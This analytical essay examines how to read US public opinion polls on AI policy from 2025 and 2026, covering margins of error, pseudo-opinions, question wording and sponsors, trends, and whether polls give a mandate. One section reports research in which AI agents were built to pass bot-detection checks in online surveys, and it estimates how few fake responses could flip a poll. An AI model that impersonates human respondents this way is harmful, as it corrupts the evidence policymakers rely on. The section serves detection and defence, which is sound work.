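A simple random sample of 1,007 voters would have a margin of error of 3.1 points, but the AI Policy Institute reported 4.2 points for its poll of that size. The design effect is the square of the ratio of the two margins, (4.2/3.1)², or about 1.8. For AP-NORC's September 2026 poll, Labow gives a margin of 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 for a simple random sample, so the design effect is about 1.9.

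The table adds five surveys, including one of likely voters conducted for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) and a summer survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which publishes its design effect. The last column is the number of respondents divided by the design effect, before rounding.

| Survey | Respondents | Simple random margin | Reported margin | Design effect | Equivalent simple random sample |
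|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 2,960 |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 1,140 |
| CBS News/YouGov, May 2026 | 2,064 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1,320 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 1,320 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 790 |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 540 |
| Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 1,004 | 3.1 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 430 |
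| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2,000 |

A design effect of 1.0 would mean that weighting did not reduce the precision of the institute's 2025 survey. Bryson Gillette did weight the sample to match the population, so it seems to have reported the margin of error for a simple random sample without adjusting it for weighting. If the true design effect was between 1.6 and 2.3, the margin was about 3 points. That wouldn't change the survey's main findings, but a reader who compares ±2.2 with AP-NORC's ±2.9 will wrongly conclude that the institute's poll was more precise. Napolitan News Service (2026) likewise reports a margin of 3.1 points for 1,000 voters, which is the figure for a simple random sample.

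CBS News's poll has a larger equivalent sample size than AP-NORC's, but this doesn't make it more accurate, because equivalent sample size doesn't account for error from who joins YouGov's opt-in panel.

The loss of precision matters most for subgroups. A simple random sample of 200 people has a margin of error of 6.9 points. With a design effect of 1.8, the margin rises to 9.3 points, so a result of 50% could reflect true support anywhere from 41% to 59%. Real polls have subgroups of about this size. The 256 independents in a July poll by AP-NORC (2026) had a margin of 8.2 points, and the AI Policy Institute says that its smallest groups, such as single age bands, had roughly 200 to 400 people. The institute reports that 50% of voters aged 18 to 34 preferred mandatory federal review of AI models to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters. Young voters were probably less supportive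 of mandatory review, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

The difference between two groups of 200 has a margin of error of about 13 points. The institute found that 73% of the oldest voters and 41% of the youngest were more concerned than excited about AI, a 32-point gap that is well outside that margin. Its claim that "partisan differences are negligible" is harder to establish. Eighty-two percent of Democrats and 77% of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation. The survey had about 339 Republicans, and if it had a similar number of Democrats, the margin on that 5-point gap is about 8 points, so the true gap could be zero or as large as 13 points. Small gaps on several other questions make a very large one unlikely, but a poll of this size can't show that the parties agree.

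### Finding answers that people made up on the spot

A perfect sample of the public would include many people who had never thought about AI policy. Some will say so if the survey lets them. Others will give a pseudo-opinion, an answer they make up on the spot. After its 2023 survey, Rethink Priorities wrote that the topic was complicated and probably new to most respondents, so more work was needed to ensure that its questions measured "meaningful attitudes, rather than pseudo-opinions".

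The simplest precaution is to offer "not sure" as an answer. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that about a fifth of respondents choose it on some AI questions. When Pew asked people whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, 33% weren't sure, 43% expected harm and 24% expected benefit. Yam compares the unsure to undecided voters, whose answers may change with events. In the Napolitan survey, 23% weren't sure whether light regulation or losing the AI lead to China was the greater risk. Some people still guess rather than admit they have no view, so the share who choose "not sure" probably understates how many have none.

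Asking the same people again can reveal some of these guesses. Suppose that some respondents have no view and choose "faster" or "slower" at random each time, while everyone else gives the same answer twice. Half of the guessers will change sides by chance, so:

share guessing = 2 × share who change sides

If 15% of respondents change sides between two interviews a month apart, about 30% are guessing. Suppose 65% choose "slower" in each interview. The guessers contribute 15 points to each side, leaving 50% who really prefer slower development and 20% who prefer faster. Among people with a real preference, 71% want AI to slow down, so in this case the pseudo-opinions make the majority look smaller than it is.

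The example also shows why a steady overall result is weak evidence of settled opinions. YouGov's results on a six-month pause hardly changed after mid-April 2023, but it polled different people each time, and many of them might have answered differently a week later. Few AI polls have reported how many people change their answers. The Annenberg center may already have the data, since 1,241 of the 1,320 adults in its summer survey appear to have also taken part in the spring. Some people do change their minds in a few months, so the calculation gives an upper limit on random guessing.

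Some people guess in the same direction every time, for example by always agreeing. Pollsters can detect them with reversed items, like the AIMS statements that supported and opposed regulation to slow AI. The pollster should count how many individuals agreed with both statements, rather than only comparing averages for the whole sample, and then check whether the main results change when those people are excluded.

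An attention check is a question that tests whether someone is reading, often by telling them which answer to pick. It detects carelessness, but someone who reads carefully may still have no opinion. Pollsters differ in how they handle people who fail. The AI Policy Institute gives them less weight, while Rethink Priorities left them out. AP-NORC removed 83 interviews from its July poll because people had skipped at least half the questions, finished in under a third of the typical time or given the same answer throughout every grid of questions. Pew removed only two respondents in June, for leaving many questions blank or always choosing the first or last option.

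Careless answering also affects the split-ballot experiments in earlier sections. Langer Research (2026) quotes a finding by Pape and Price that in probability panels, disengaged respondents are far less common and question wording has less effect than in opt-in panels. Most of the wording experiments on AI used opt-in samples, so they may overstate how much wording would change the general public's answers.

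Pollsters can also ask people to explain their answers. In a Pew survey that Yam discussed, 57% rated the risks of AI to society as high or very high. Pew asked this group to explain why in their own words, and 27% mentioned the loss of human abilities and connections, 18% inaccurate information, 17% loss of control over AI, 11% misuse and 9% job losses. Many people could therefore give reasons for their rating, although some drew those reasons from the film *The Terminator*.

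The reasons also help readers interpret agreement with a ready-made statement. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 84% agreed that losing control of AI was a serious risk and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it. In Pew's survey, 17% of the 57%, or about one adult in ten, raised loss of control unprompted. The surveys covered different groups at different times, and people may hold an opinion without volunteering it. Even so, many of that 84% had probably given the subject little thought.

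Knowledge questions can show whether people who understand the topic answer differently. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 91% of people who scored high on a test of their knowledge of AI's abilities thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers. Possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI according to 79% of high scorers and 48% of low scorers. The test partly measures alarm about AI, which may explain some of the difference on extinction but not the difference on disease. Low scorers may have had weaker opinions about both.

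Asking people to rate their own knowledge is a poor substitute for testing it. Only 8% of people who scored high on a knowledge test thought that something would prevent the development of expert-level AI, compared with 26% of low scorers. Among people who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert, 25% thought so, about the same as among low scorers.

### Agreeing with rival positions

Public arguments about AI often set three positions against each other: that advanced AI could endanger humanity, that present problems such as biased algorithms and lost privacy should come first, and that AI should be developed faster for its benefits. In its Pulse survey of early 2025, Rethink Priorities asked 2,818 American adults to rate statements of these positions from −3 (disagreement) to +3 (agreement). It split the sample between two versions of the statement about present problems, one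 that simply expressed concern about ethical problems and one that said they should take priority over more speculative harms.

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Ethical problems are a concern | 1.4 |
| AI poses a significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethical problems should take priority over speculative harms | 1.0 |
| AI development should accelerate | −0.3 |

On average, people agreed that AI poses a significant danger. They also agreed, on average, that ethical problems matter more than speculative harms, a phrase specialists often apply to that danger. People who agreed more with one statement tended to agree more with the other. Campaigners on either side of the argument could cite the survey as public support for their priorities.

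Acquiescence alone can't explain this. People who agree with everything would also have agreed with acceleration, but the respondents who most favored the cautious statements tended to like acceleration least. They were evidently responding to the content of the statements. Rethink Priorities suggests that most people are concerned about AI in general and don't share specialists' disagreement over which risks deserve attention. The split sample supports this, since agreement rose from 1.0 to 1.4 when agreeing no longer meant putting one kind of harm above the other. About 1,400 people saw each version, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

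These answers seem to reflect real opinions about whether to worry, but much weaker ones about which risk is most worrying. To find out which risk the public would put first, a pollster has to make people choose, and should offer "both equally" as an answer.

### Fake and AI-generated respondents

People were inventing identities to earn survey payments long before chatbots could fill in a questionnaire. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes Litman's finding that many supposed bots were people abroad with little English. Langer Research's slides include a US indictment of eight people accused of billing $10 million for fraudulent survey data.

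AI makes this kind of fraud cheaper and harder to spot. In 2025, Dartmouth College political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 checks for automated answers, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. The agent kept a consistent identity throughout a survey. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) reports that adding between 10 and 52 fake responses would have changed the predicted winner in seven national polls before the 2024 election.

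Those numbers are small because the race was close. If every fake respondent backs the side that is behind, then:

fake responses needed to erase a lead = real respondents × lead

In a poll of 1,000 people, ten fake responses for the trailing option erase a one-point lead. Voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred mandatory standards to a ban by 45 points, so erasing that lead would have taken about 450 fakes. Most of the majorities for caution about AI are too large for a few dozen fakes to matter, but a few could easily tip an even split, such as the one among MAGA voters in POLITICO's poll.

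Fake respondents can also distort results for small groups, particularly groups defined by an unusual characteristic that people report about themselves. Suppose an online survey of 1,000 includes 970 genuine respondents, 2% of whom work in AI, and 30 fakes who answer every yes-or-no question at random. About 19 genuine respondents and 15 fakes will say they work in AI, so fakes will make up 3% of the sample but 44% of its apparent AI workers. NORC notes that Pew and others have found implausible answers to be most common among hard-to-reach groups. This is a reason for caution about the surprising support for unrestricted development among AI workers in the Future of Life Institute's survey, although nobody has shown that fakes caused it.

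Researchers disagree about how common AI respondents are. The largest independent comparison is by Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They gave the same survey to AI agents, to 211 people they met in person, and to samples from seven online platforms. They then chose the five detection tests that best separated people from AI agents. Only 2.4% of the people they had met failed any of them. On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% for a sample drawn from MTurk. Prolific's rate was statistically indistinguishable from that of the people met in person. The rate was about 9% for Verasight and 12% for a service of Cint, the company that supplied the AI Policy Institute's respondents, but these two figures are rough because the samples had only 105 and 76 people. Some of the failures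 may also have been real people who looked up answers or pasted text.

Suspected AI answers changed a result in the same study. Respondents rated how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys, and the MTurk sample was significantly more approving than the verified humans. Once Zhang and colleagues removed the suspicious responses, the difference was no longer significant.

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring study, which flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Prolific paid for the study, supplied the detection tool and employs some of the researchers. Westwood objects that the company has a financial interest in the answer and that outsiders can't check the tool. The researchers also used participants with high approval ratings, who were probably more reliable than most.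 Still, in both studies, the problem varied enormously between platforms and was worst on MTurk. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that headlines overstated what Westwood had shown. His agent could complete a survey once someone gave it a link, but he didn't show that it could join a panel, build up a believable history and answer repeatedly without anyone noticing. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. Panels such as Prolific keep a permanent identity for each member, check their devices and look for suspicious patterns across many surveys.

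Zhang and colleagues found that an AI agent could evade their tests if its designer knew exactly what they were. Running the agent cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid only $1, so anyone using it to earn money would lose money instead. That loss might not deter someone who wanted to influence lawmakers by skewing a poll on AI policy.

Real people can also have a chatbot answer for them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open-ended question. Some may have had innocent reasons, but pollsters can no longer assume that a fluent explanation of an opinion comes from someone who holds it.

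Probability panels are better protected against bogus respondents because nobody can join without an invitation. Pew Research Center (2026) describes randomly recruited polls as generally immune to such respondents. Panel members could still ask a chatbot for answers, but Pew notes that each member has a single account and takes fewer than two surveys a month on average, so they would gain little by automating their responses. Pew and NORC both run probability panels and so have an interest in promoting them, but the evidence from opt-in platforms supports their claims.

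Pollsters who can only afford an opt-in sample should ask the supplier how it verifies people and whether it verifies every respondent. NORC warns that suppliers often verify only their core panel, then recruit from other sources when they run short of respondents. Pollsters should also add their own checks, keep the details private until the interviews are over, and change the checks between surveys.

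NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) warns that excluding too many people can distort the results, since some of those who look suspicious are genuine and differ from the rest of the sample. For example, a slow reader who fails an attention check may be the kind of person that opt-in panels lack. The safest course is to set the exclusion rules before seeing any answers about AI, and to publish the main results both with and without the people those rules removed.

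## What the answers can and cannot tell policymakers

Few policymakers see a poll's raw data. A legislator usually gets a percentage, the sponsor's name and a sentence saying what it all means. Anyone with an hour and the published questionnaires can do better:

1. Find other polls on the same subject, from different sponsors and with different wordings.
2. Trust the direction of the result before its exact size.
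3. To learn whether opinion has changed, follow one question whose wording stayed the same.
4. Compare the question with the decision at hand. If respondents weighed different options from the ones before the legislature, their answers are only indirect evidence.

### Direction before size

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026, on the website Our World in Data) compares five surveys of American attitudes to AI. It uses only probability samples, because opt-in polls can be badly wrong. One such poll found that a fifth of US adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did so when Pew put the same question to its probability panel.

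Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, but the margins varied widely. The table shows four of the surveys. Its Annenberg Public Policy Center figures come from the spring survey, while Roser used the summer one.

| Survey, 2026 | Negative answer | Positive answer | Mixed answer | Negative minus positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 52% more concerned than excited | 9% more excited | 37% | +43 |
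| Gallup, May | 39% more harm than good | 9% more good | 52% | +30 |
| Annenberg, February–March | 42% negative impact | 17% positive | About a third | +25 |
| Quinnipiac, March | 55% more harm | 34% more good | None reported | +21 |

The fifth survey, by Ipsos, found that 17% thought AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

An opponent of AI could cite Pew to say that critics outnumber enthusiasts by nearly six to one, while a supporter could cite Quinnipiac to put the ratio at about 1.6 to one. Much of the gap comes from the mixed answer. If the people who gave it had been forced to choose and had split evenly, Pew's ratio would have fallen to about 2.6 to one and Gallup's to 1.9 to one. An average of the four results would not be meaningful, because the pollsters asked different questions. Together, the results support the modest claim that more Americans lean against AI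 than towards it.

The direction of public opinion is also less certain when every poll on a subject offers similar options. In the AI Policy Institute's questions on data centres, a ban beat one alternative and lost to the other. Readers should therefore look for at least one poll whose options favour the other side, or whose sponsor would have preferred a different result. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the United States to stay ahead in AI, so its finding that majorities support regulation deserves more weight than the same finding from a group that campaigns for regulation.

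Even careful readers of polls can slightly overstate what the answers show. Roser reports that 73% of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026 were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. Many respondents probably do believe this, but "somewhat concerned" is also a natural answer for someone who has just encountered the idea in the question.

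### Following one question over time

For several years, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The results below come from Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*, and the dates of the earlier surveys come from a list of results Pew Research Center (2025) published.

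| Date | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern in Pew's surveys rose by 15 points in under five years, and 14 of those points came in the eight months after December 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Since then the figure has moved by no more than chance could explain. The summary of Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern internationally, with a sudden shift between 2022 and 2023 and little change afterwards, so the jump is unlikely to result from something peculiar to Pew's panel.

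The wording also changed slightly. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" after explaining that they learn human tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. Pew treats all six results as one trend and mentions the difference in a footnote. Starting the trend in December 2022 avoids the change in wording and reduces the rise by only one percentage point.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys with Bentley University, reports that the share of respondents who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. From 2025 to 2026, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73% to 79%, and trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% to 27%.

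Between 2023 and 2025, Gallup found that attitudes improved by 9 points, while responses to Pew's most similar question moved by 2 points. Neither pollster changed its wording, and both may be right, because a person can decide that AI does less harm than they feared and still be uneasy about encountering it everywhere. A single account of the whole period should rely on what both trends show, which is that overall opinion was almost exactly as negative in 2026 as in 2023.

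The total barely changed, from 40% to 39%, but the share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Adults under 30 make up about a fifth of the adult population, so the share among older adults must have fallen from about 42% to 37%. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) reports that young adults also drove a rise in concern about what AI will do to education and the environment in Pew's October survey of 5,273 people. More Americans than before also worried that AI was moving too fast.

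Opinion on a particular project can change much faster than opinion on the technology. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to a data centre near respondents' homes rose by 12 points, to 61%, between the spring and summer of 2026. Expectations of AI's effect on the country and the share who wanted more regulation hardly changed. A councillor deciding on a data centre could not have learned of the rise in opposition from the general questions.

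### Comparing countries

Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous. Ipsos's *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* adds that people in English-speaking countries were especially nervous, and that Americans were the most likely to expect AI to harm their country's economy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which draws on several international surveys, also finds that people in Southeast Asian countries are the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it.

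Several surveys show the same regional pattern, so it is probably real. Its size is harder to judge because people in different countries have different habits when answering surveys. In some places it is more polite to agree than to disagree, and in others people avoid the ends of a scale.

A country that ranks near the top for both excitement and nervousness about AI may simply have more people who tend to agree with survey statements. Suppose that in two countries 50% of people are excited about AI and 45% are nervous, but in one of them a fifth of those who disagree with a statement say yes anyway. A survey there will find 60% excited and 56% nervous, although the two publics feel the same. Subtracting the nervous figure from the excited one removes most of this distortion, since the gap is 4 points in that country and 5 in the other. Ipsos notes that the same people are often both excited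 and nervous, which is a good reason to publish the two answers together.

Translation can change the meaning of a survey question. German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security, so a German asked about AI *Sicherheit* may think of hackers, while an American asked about AI safety may think of a system out of control. The French *concerné* usually means "affected", so a translator who used it for "concerned" would turn a question about worry into one about who will feel the effects. Survey teams usually have a second translator translate the text back, which catches errors of this kind but not words that are correct but stronger or weaker than the original. To find those, the team has to interview people in each country about what they understood.

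In countries where many people lack internet access, online surveys overrepresent richer, more urban and better-educated people, who may be unusually keen on new technology. This could explain some of the optimism in poorer countries.

People's tendency to agree out of politeness can't explain every difference between countries. When Lundgren and Tallberg made respondents choose between proposals, the preference for safety over innovation still ranged from about 1 point in China to 22 points in the United Kingdom, though translation and sampling may have contributed to the gap.

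Researchers can also ask everyone to rate how strict the rules are in the same invented case, such as a government that lets companies release any AI model after their own tests. If people in one country call this "very strict" and people in another call it "lax", researchers know that the two groups use the words differently and can adjust their other answers.

### How 76% and 16% can both be right

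In June 2025 the technology industry group TechNet announced that 76% of voters preferred a single national AI policy. A year later the AI Policy Institute found that only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI. Lobbyists could use the first figure to argue for overriding state laws and the second to argue against it.

TechNet's *National AI Attitudes Survey* (2025) gives the questions the polling firm Morning Consult asked 2,065 registered voters. The AI Policy Institute results come from its June 2026 poll.

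| | TechNet, June 2025 | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Which would you prefer, "even if neither is exactly right"? | "Which comes closer to your view?" |
| National rules | "A single national development policy around artificial intelligence": 71% at first, 76% later | "States should not be allowed to regulate AI": 16% |
| State rules | "50 individual states mandating their own development policies around artificial intelligence": 29%, then 24% | "States should be allowed to set their own AI regulations": 20% |
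| State rules for now | Not offered | "States should be allowed to regulate AI until Congress passes federal legislation": 50% |
| Not sure | Not offered | 14% |

TechNet asked what the final arrangement should be, but not what states may do before Congress passes a law. The institute's survey covered that period with a middle option, state rules now and federal rules later, which half of its respondents chose. Most of them would presumably have chosen the national policy in TechNet's survey.

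The two polls' results are surprisingly close. Adding the institute's 50% and 16% gives 66% who would have states give way to Congress sooner or later. Excluding unsure respondents, that share rises to 77%, with 23% for permanent state rules. TechNet's split was 76% to 24%. The match is partly luck, since the polls were a year apart and used different samples, but the results don't conflict.

Each sponsor could also count the same people as supporters. AI Policy Institute adds the 50% to the 20% who favour permanent state rules and reports that 70% want states to keep some authority. A supporter of national rules could just as correctly add the same 50% to the other side and get 66%.

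TechNet's 76% is also weak because voters gave that answer after a series of items that mostly favored one side. They first chose the national policy by 71% to 29%, which is the better measure of current opinion. They then answered nine more items, most of which gave reasons for national rules, such as competition with China or the burden on small companies. Only one mentioned a case for the states, that federal regulation is too slow. Morning Consult then repeated the original question and got 76%. The announcement by TechNet (2025) gives only this second figure and says that voters had heard "about options for regulating AI development", which leaves out that most of the items favored national rules. A repeat of the survey that November found nearly the same result, with 71% before the arguments and 75% after them.

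The November poll also shows how a summary can change the meaning of a question. Its list of findings reports that a large majority agreed that state and local authorities "should not set security standards" for AI. In the full results that TechNet published with the list, the phrase was "national security standards". Many people who want the federal government to handle national security would also be happy for their state to protect them from fraud.

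Other sponsors have worded their questions differently. According to Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 73% of voters want both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, and 59% opposed a budget bill's ten-year bar on state rules. Institute for Family Studies polling also found about three-to-one opposition to such a bar. If the 73% who want both and the 71% in TechNet's first question describe the same public, at least 44% of voters want rules at both levels but pick the national policy when they can have only one. This is plausible, because 70% of TechNet's respondents agreed that national standards could still let states address their residents' concerns.

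Which poll is relevant depends on the bill. If Congress proposed to bar state laws and put nothing in their place, the institute's question would be closer to the decision, and its results suggest that few voters would approve. If Congress had already written detailed rules and had to decide whether states could add to them, TechNet's question would be more useful, though it would still leave out the popular answer "both". The Senate draft of September 2026 falls between these cases because it would override state laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies. If it passed, some people who chose "until Congress passes federal legislation" would say that Congress had now done so, while others would find the new rules too weak to replace the state laws. None of these polls asked respondents which view they would take.

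### What a majority can't settle

Suppose a survey respondent says she would accept a two-year delay in AI's benefits if it reduced the risk of a catastrophe by at least one percentage point. She is as well placed as a machine learning expert to make that judgment about values and risk. But whether the delay would reduce the risk that much is a factual question. It might give safety researchers time to catch up, but it might also let less careful developers take the lead, or allow computing power to accumulate so that progress jumps when the slowdown ends. Polling more people wouldn't show which of these would happen.

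When a poll finds 64% in favour of slowing AI, some of that support depends on an unstated belief that a slowdown would make people safer. If most supporters want a slowdown for that reason, and it would actually make them less safe, their answers are a reason to vote against it. Pollsters could find out how many do by asking supporters whether they would still want a slowdown if it left the risk unchanged. Some would say yes, because they care more about jobs or schools than about catastrophes. Asking specialists instead doesn't settle the question, because AI researchers are split almost evenly on the best speed.

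Broad support also leaves most of a bill unwritten. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The institute acknowledges that it did not specify a mechanism, and describes three kinds that experts discuss:

- controls on the specialised chips that train and run the systems, for example through licences;
- controls on a system already in use, such as cutting off customers' access or removing some of its abilities;
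- physical control of the data centre's power and network connections.

A legislator can fairly cite the 86% result as evidence that people want humans to stay in control of AI, but not as support for licensing chips. The different ways of keeping humans in control would cost different companies different amounts and give different officials the power to act, and one of them might not work on a model that someone had copied elsewhere. The institute notes that researchers regard reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem, so the 86% may have asked for something that no one can yet guarantee.

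The institute came closer to a real decision when it asked about the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Respondents read what the bill would do, including its effect on non-disclosure agreements, along with one argument for it and one against. They supported it by 69% to 14%. But they judged only a summary of four or five sentences, so the result would not help a senator who wanted to amend one clause.

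### Caring enough to vote

The number of people who support a policy doesn't show how many care about it. The AP Voter Poll surveyed about 80,000 people in all 50 states during the 2026 midterm elections (PBS News, *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). About 4 in 10 named the economy as the country's most important issue, and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy (PBS News, *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues*, 2026). That leaves roughly 3 in 10 for all other issues, including AI, immigration and health care.

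In May, Fox News had reported that voters saw AI regulation as urgent. The two findings are compatible, because people can call any number of issues urgent but can name only one as the most important. Allowing only one answer probably understates concern about AI, since someone who fears losing a job to it may well answer "the economy". Still, a candidate shouldn't expect a large majority for AI rules to affect votes as much as a large majority on prices.

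Polls also commonly ask people to predict how important AI will become as a political issue. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% thought it would become more important and 15% thought it would become less important. These answers are forecasts about politics in general, so a voter can expect AI to become more important without intending to base their own vote on it.

A small minority that cares a great deal about an issue can affect an election more than a large majority that doesn't. Suppose that 650 of 1,000 voters support compulsory safety tests and 200 oppose them. If 2% of the supporters and 10% of the opponents would change their vote over the issue, a candidate who backs the tests gains 13 votes and loses 20. These figures are hypothetical, but a poll that reports only 65% support and 20% opposition doesn't show which side would change more votes.

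Asking people directly how an issue would affect their support for a bill or candidate is a weak way to measure its effect. In the Common Sense Media poll, 52% said that the provision barring state AI laws made them less likely to support the budget bill, and 15% said more likely. Many of the 52% may have already opposed the bill and used the question to say so. A better test would be a split-ballot experiment that describes the bill to two random groups and mentions the provision to only one. For elections, pollsters can use a conjoint experiment that varies candidates' positions on AI along with their party and their positions on taxes and abortion.

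Voters who care about AI may also not prefer either party on the issue. Ipsos found that neither Democrats nor Republicans had a significant advantage on it, and in AP-NORC's September poll 39% trusted neither party. Election results are therefore a poor guide to opinion on AI.

### Wanting rules without trusting the rule-makers

In a 2025 survey on American leadership in AI, RAND researchers also asked how important it was to monitor the most capable AI systems and have "a responsible entity" oversee them. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated this at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% gave it a 10. The word "responsible" helped raise these ratings, since few people would object to a responsible overseer.

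The researchers then asked whom respondents would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and "none of the above". The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose another answer, more than half picked one of the two partnerships.

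Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as a way of giving no opinion, but it could equally have been a considered rejection of every institution listed. Because the survey had no separate "not sure" option, it can't distinguish respondents who had never thought about the matter from those who had and trusted nobody. These two groups would react very differently to a new federal agency.

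Sargent and colleagues present the answers to this question as views on who should oversee advanced AI, but operating a system and inspecting it are different jobs. People who trust an airline to fly a plane may still want a government agency to certify it. Similarly, someone who chose "private firms" could strongly support public regulation.

Each extra point of importance that respondents gave to monitoring was associated with about 23% higher odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above", about 12% higher odds of choosing the US government, and about 9% lower odds of choosing private firms. The people who most wanted oversight evidently did not just want the US government to take over, even though most of the sample also thought American leadership in AI was important.

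Other surveys produce different rankings. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 71% of Americans trust independent experts to govern AI, 61% trust technology companies, 51% trust federal agencies and 37% trust elected officials. Fathom favours a large role for independent experts, so the first figure supports its own position. The figure for technology companies is far higher than Gallup's finding that 27% trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Respondents may think better of technology companies than of businesses in general, or the two pollsters may have set different standards for "trust". Until someone asks the same people both questions, it would be rash to tell legislators that the public does or doesn't trust the industry.

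A pollster can avoid some of this by naming the body that would run the test in the policy question. The pollster could ask one random third of the sample, "Should companies have to pass a safety test?", and ask another third about "a safety test run by a federal agency" and the rest about "a test run by independent experts whom the government approves." If support were 75% for the first wording and 55% for the second, lawmakers would know that naming a federal agency lowered support by 20 points.

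### People outside the sample

A perfect survey of American adults would represent about 3% of the world's population. Many of the other people will be affected by the AI that American companies build, and the Ipsos results suggest that some of them would answer differently from Americans. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier surveys, warns against generalising its findings to other parts of the world. Even a survey with perfect samples from all 32 Ipsos countries would need a rule for combining them. Counting every person equally would give India and China enormous influence, while counting every country equally would give a Belgian far more weight than an Indian.

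Surveys also leave out children, who will live longest with the consequences, and people not yet born, who can't be asked. A pollster can ask adults to consider both groups, but the answers would still be the adults' own. Answers about what is "best for humanity" are therefore opinions about humanity from a group that doesn't represent all of it.

### How much weight these polls deserve

The Future of Life Institute said that its 2025 survey gave policymakers "a clear mandate". Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) says that policymakers who act decisively "will have a strong public mandate". The Institute for Family Studies argues that lawmakers should use the democratic process to find bipartisan legislation with popular support.

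There is a serious argument for asking the public about AI. Advanced AI could change everyone's work and safety, and a few companies that nobody elected are making the main decisions. Since AI was not among the top two issues in the midterms and neither party is clearly identified with it, elections reveal very little about what voters want done. That makes surveys some of the only evidence available. They may also help offset lobbying, since a company can hire people to visit a senator's office and most voters can't. Sargent and colleagues add that even well-designed oversight can meet resistance if the public doesn't accept the body in charge.

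People who would leave the decision to experts argue that the subject is too technical and the stakes too high for the public to decide. Most respondents don't know what a safety test for a large model involves or whether a pause could be enforced. This is a good reason not to let a poll choose the test, but a weaker reason not to let the public say how much risk is acceptable. Experts have no special authority on that question, and many of the best-informed work for the companies that the rules would bind. The choice between the public and experts is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because respondents to Fathom's poll would hand much of the job to independent experts.

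A different objection comes from people who believe in elections but not in government by survey. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owed them his judgment as well as his effort, and would betray them if he sacrificed it to their opinion. Elected legislators have to fit AI rules into a budget, bargain with people who disagree, and answer for the results later. Survey respondents do none of this. In this view, survey results are not a mandate, because a mandate comes from winning an election on a programme.

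The low priority most voters give AI supports arguments both for and against relying on polls. Defenders say it is why elections can't do the job of polls, while critics say it suggests that people haven't thought hard enough about AI for their answers to bind anyone. Deliberative polls try to address the critics' concern by briefing participants first, while still consulting the public outside elections. However, their samples are small, and whoever writes the briefing may influence the answers.

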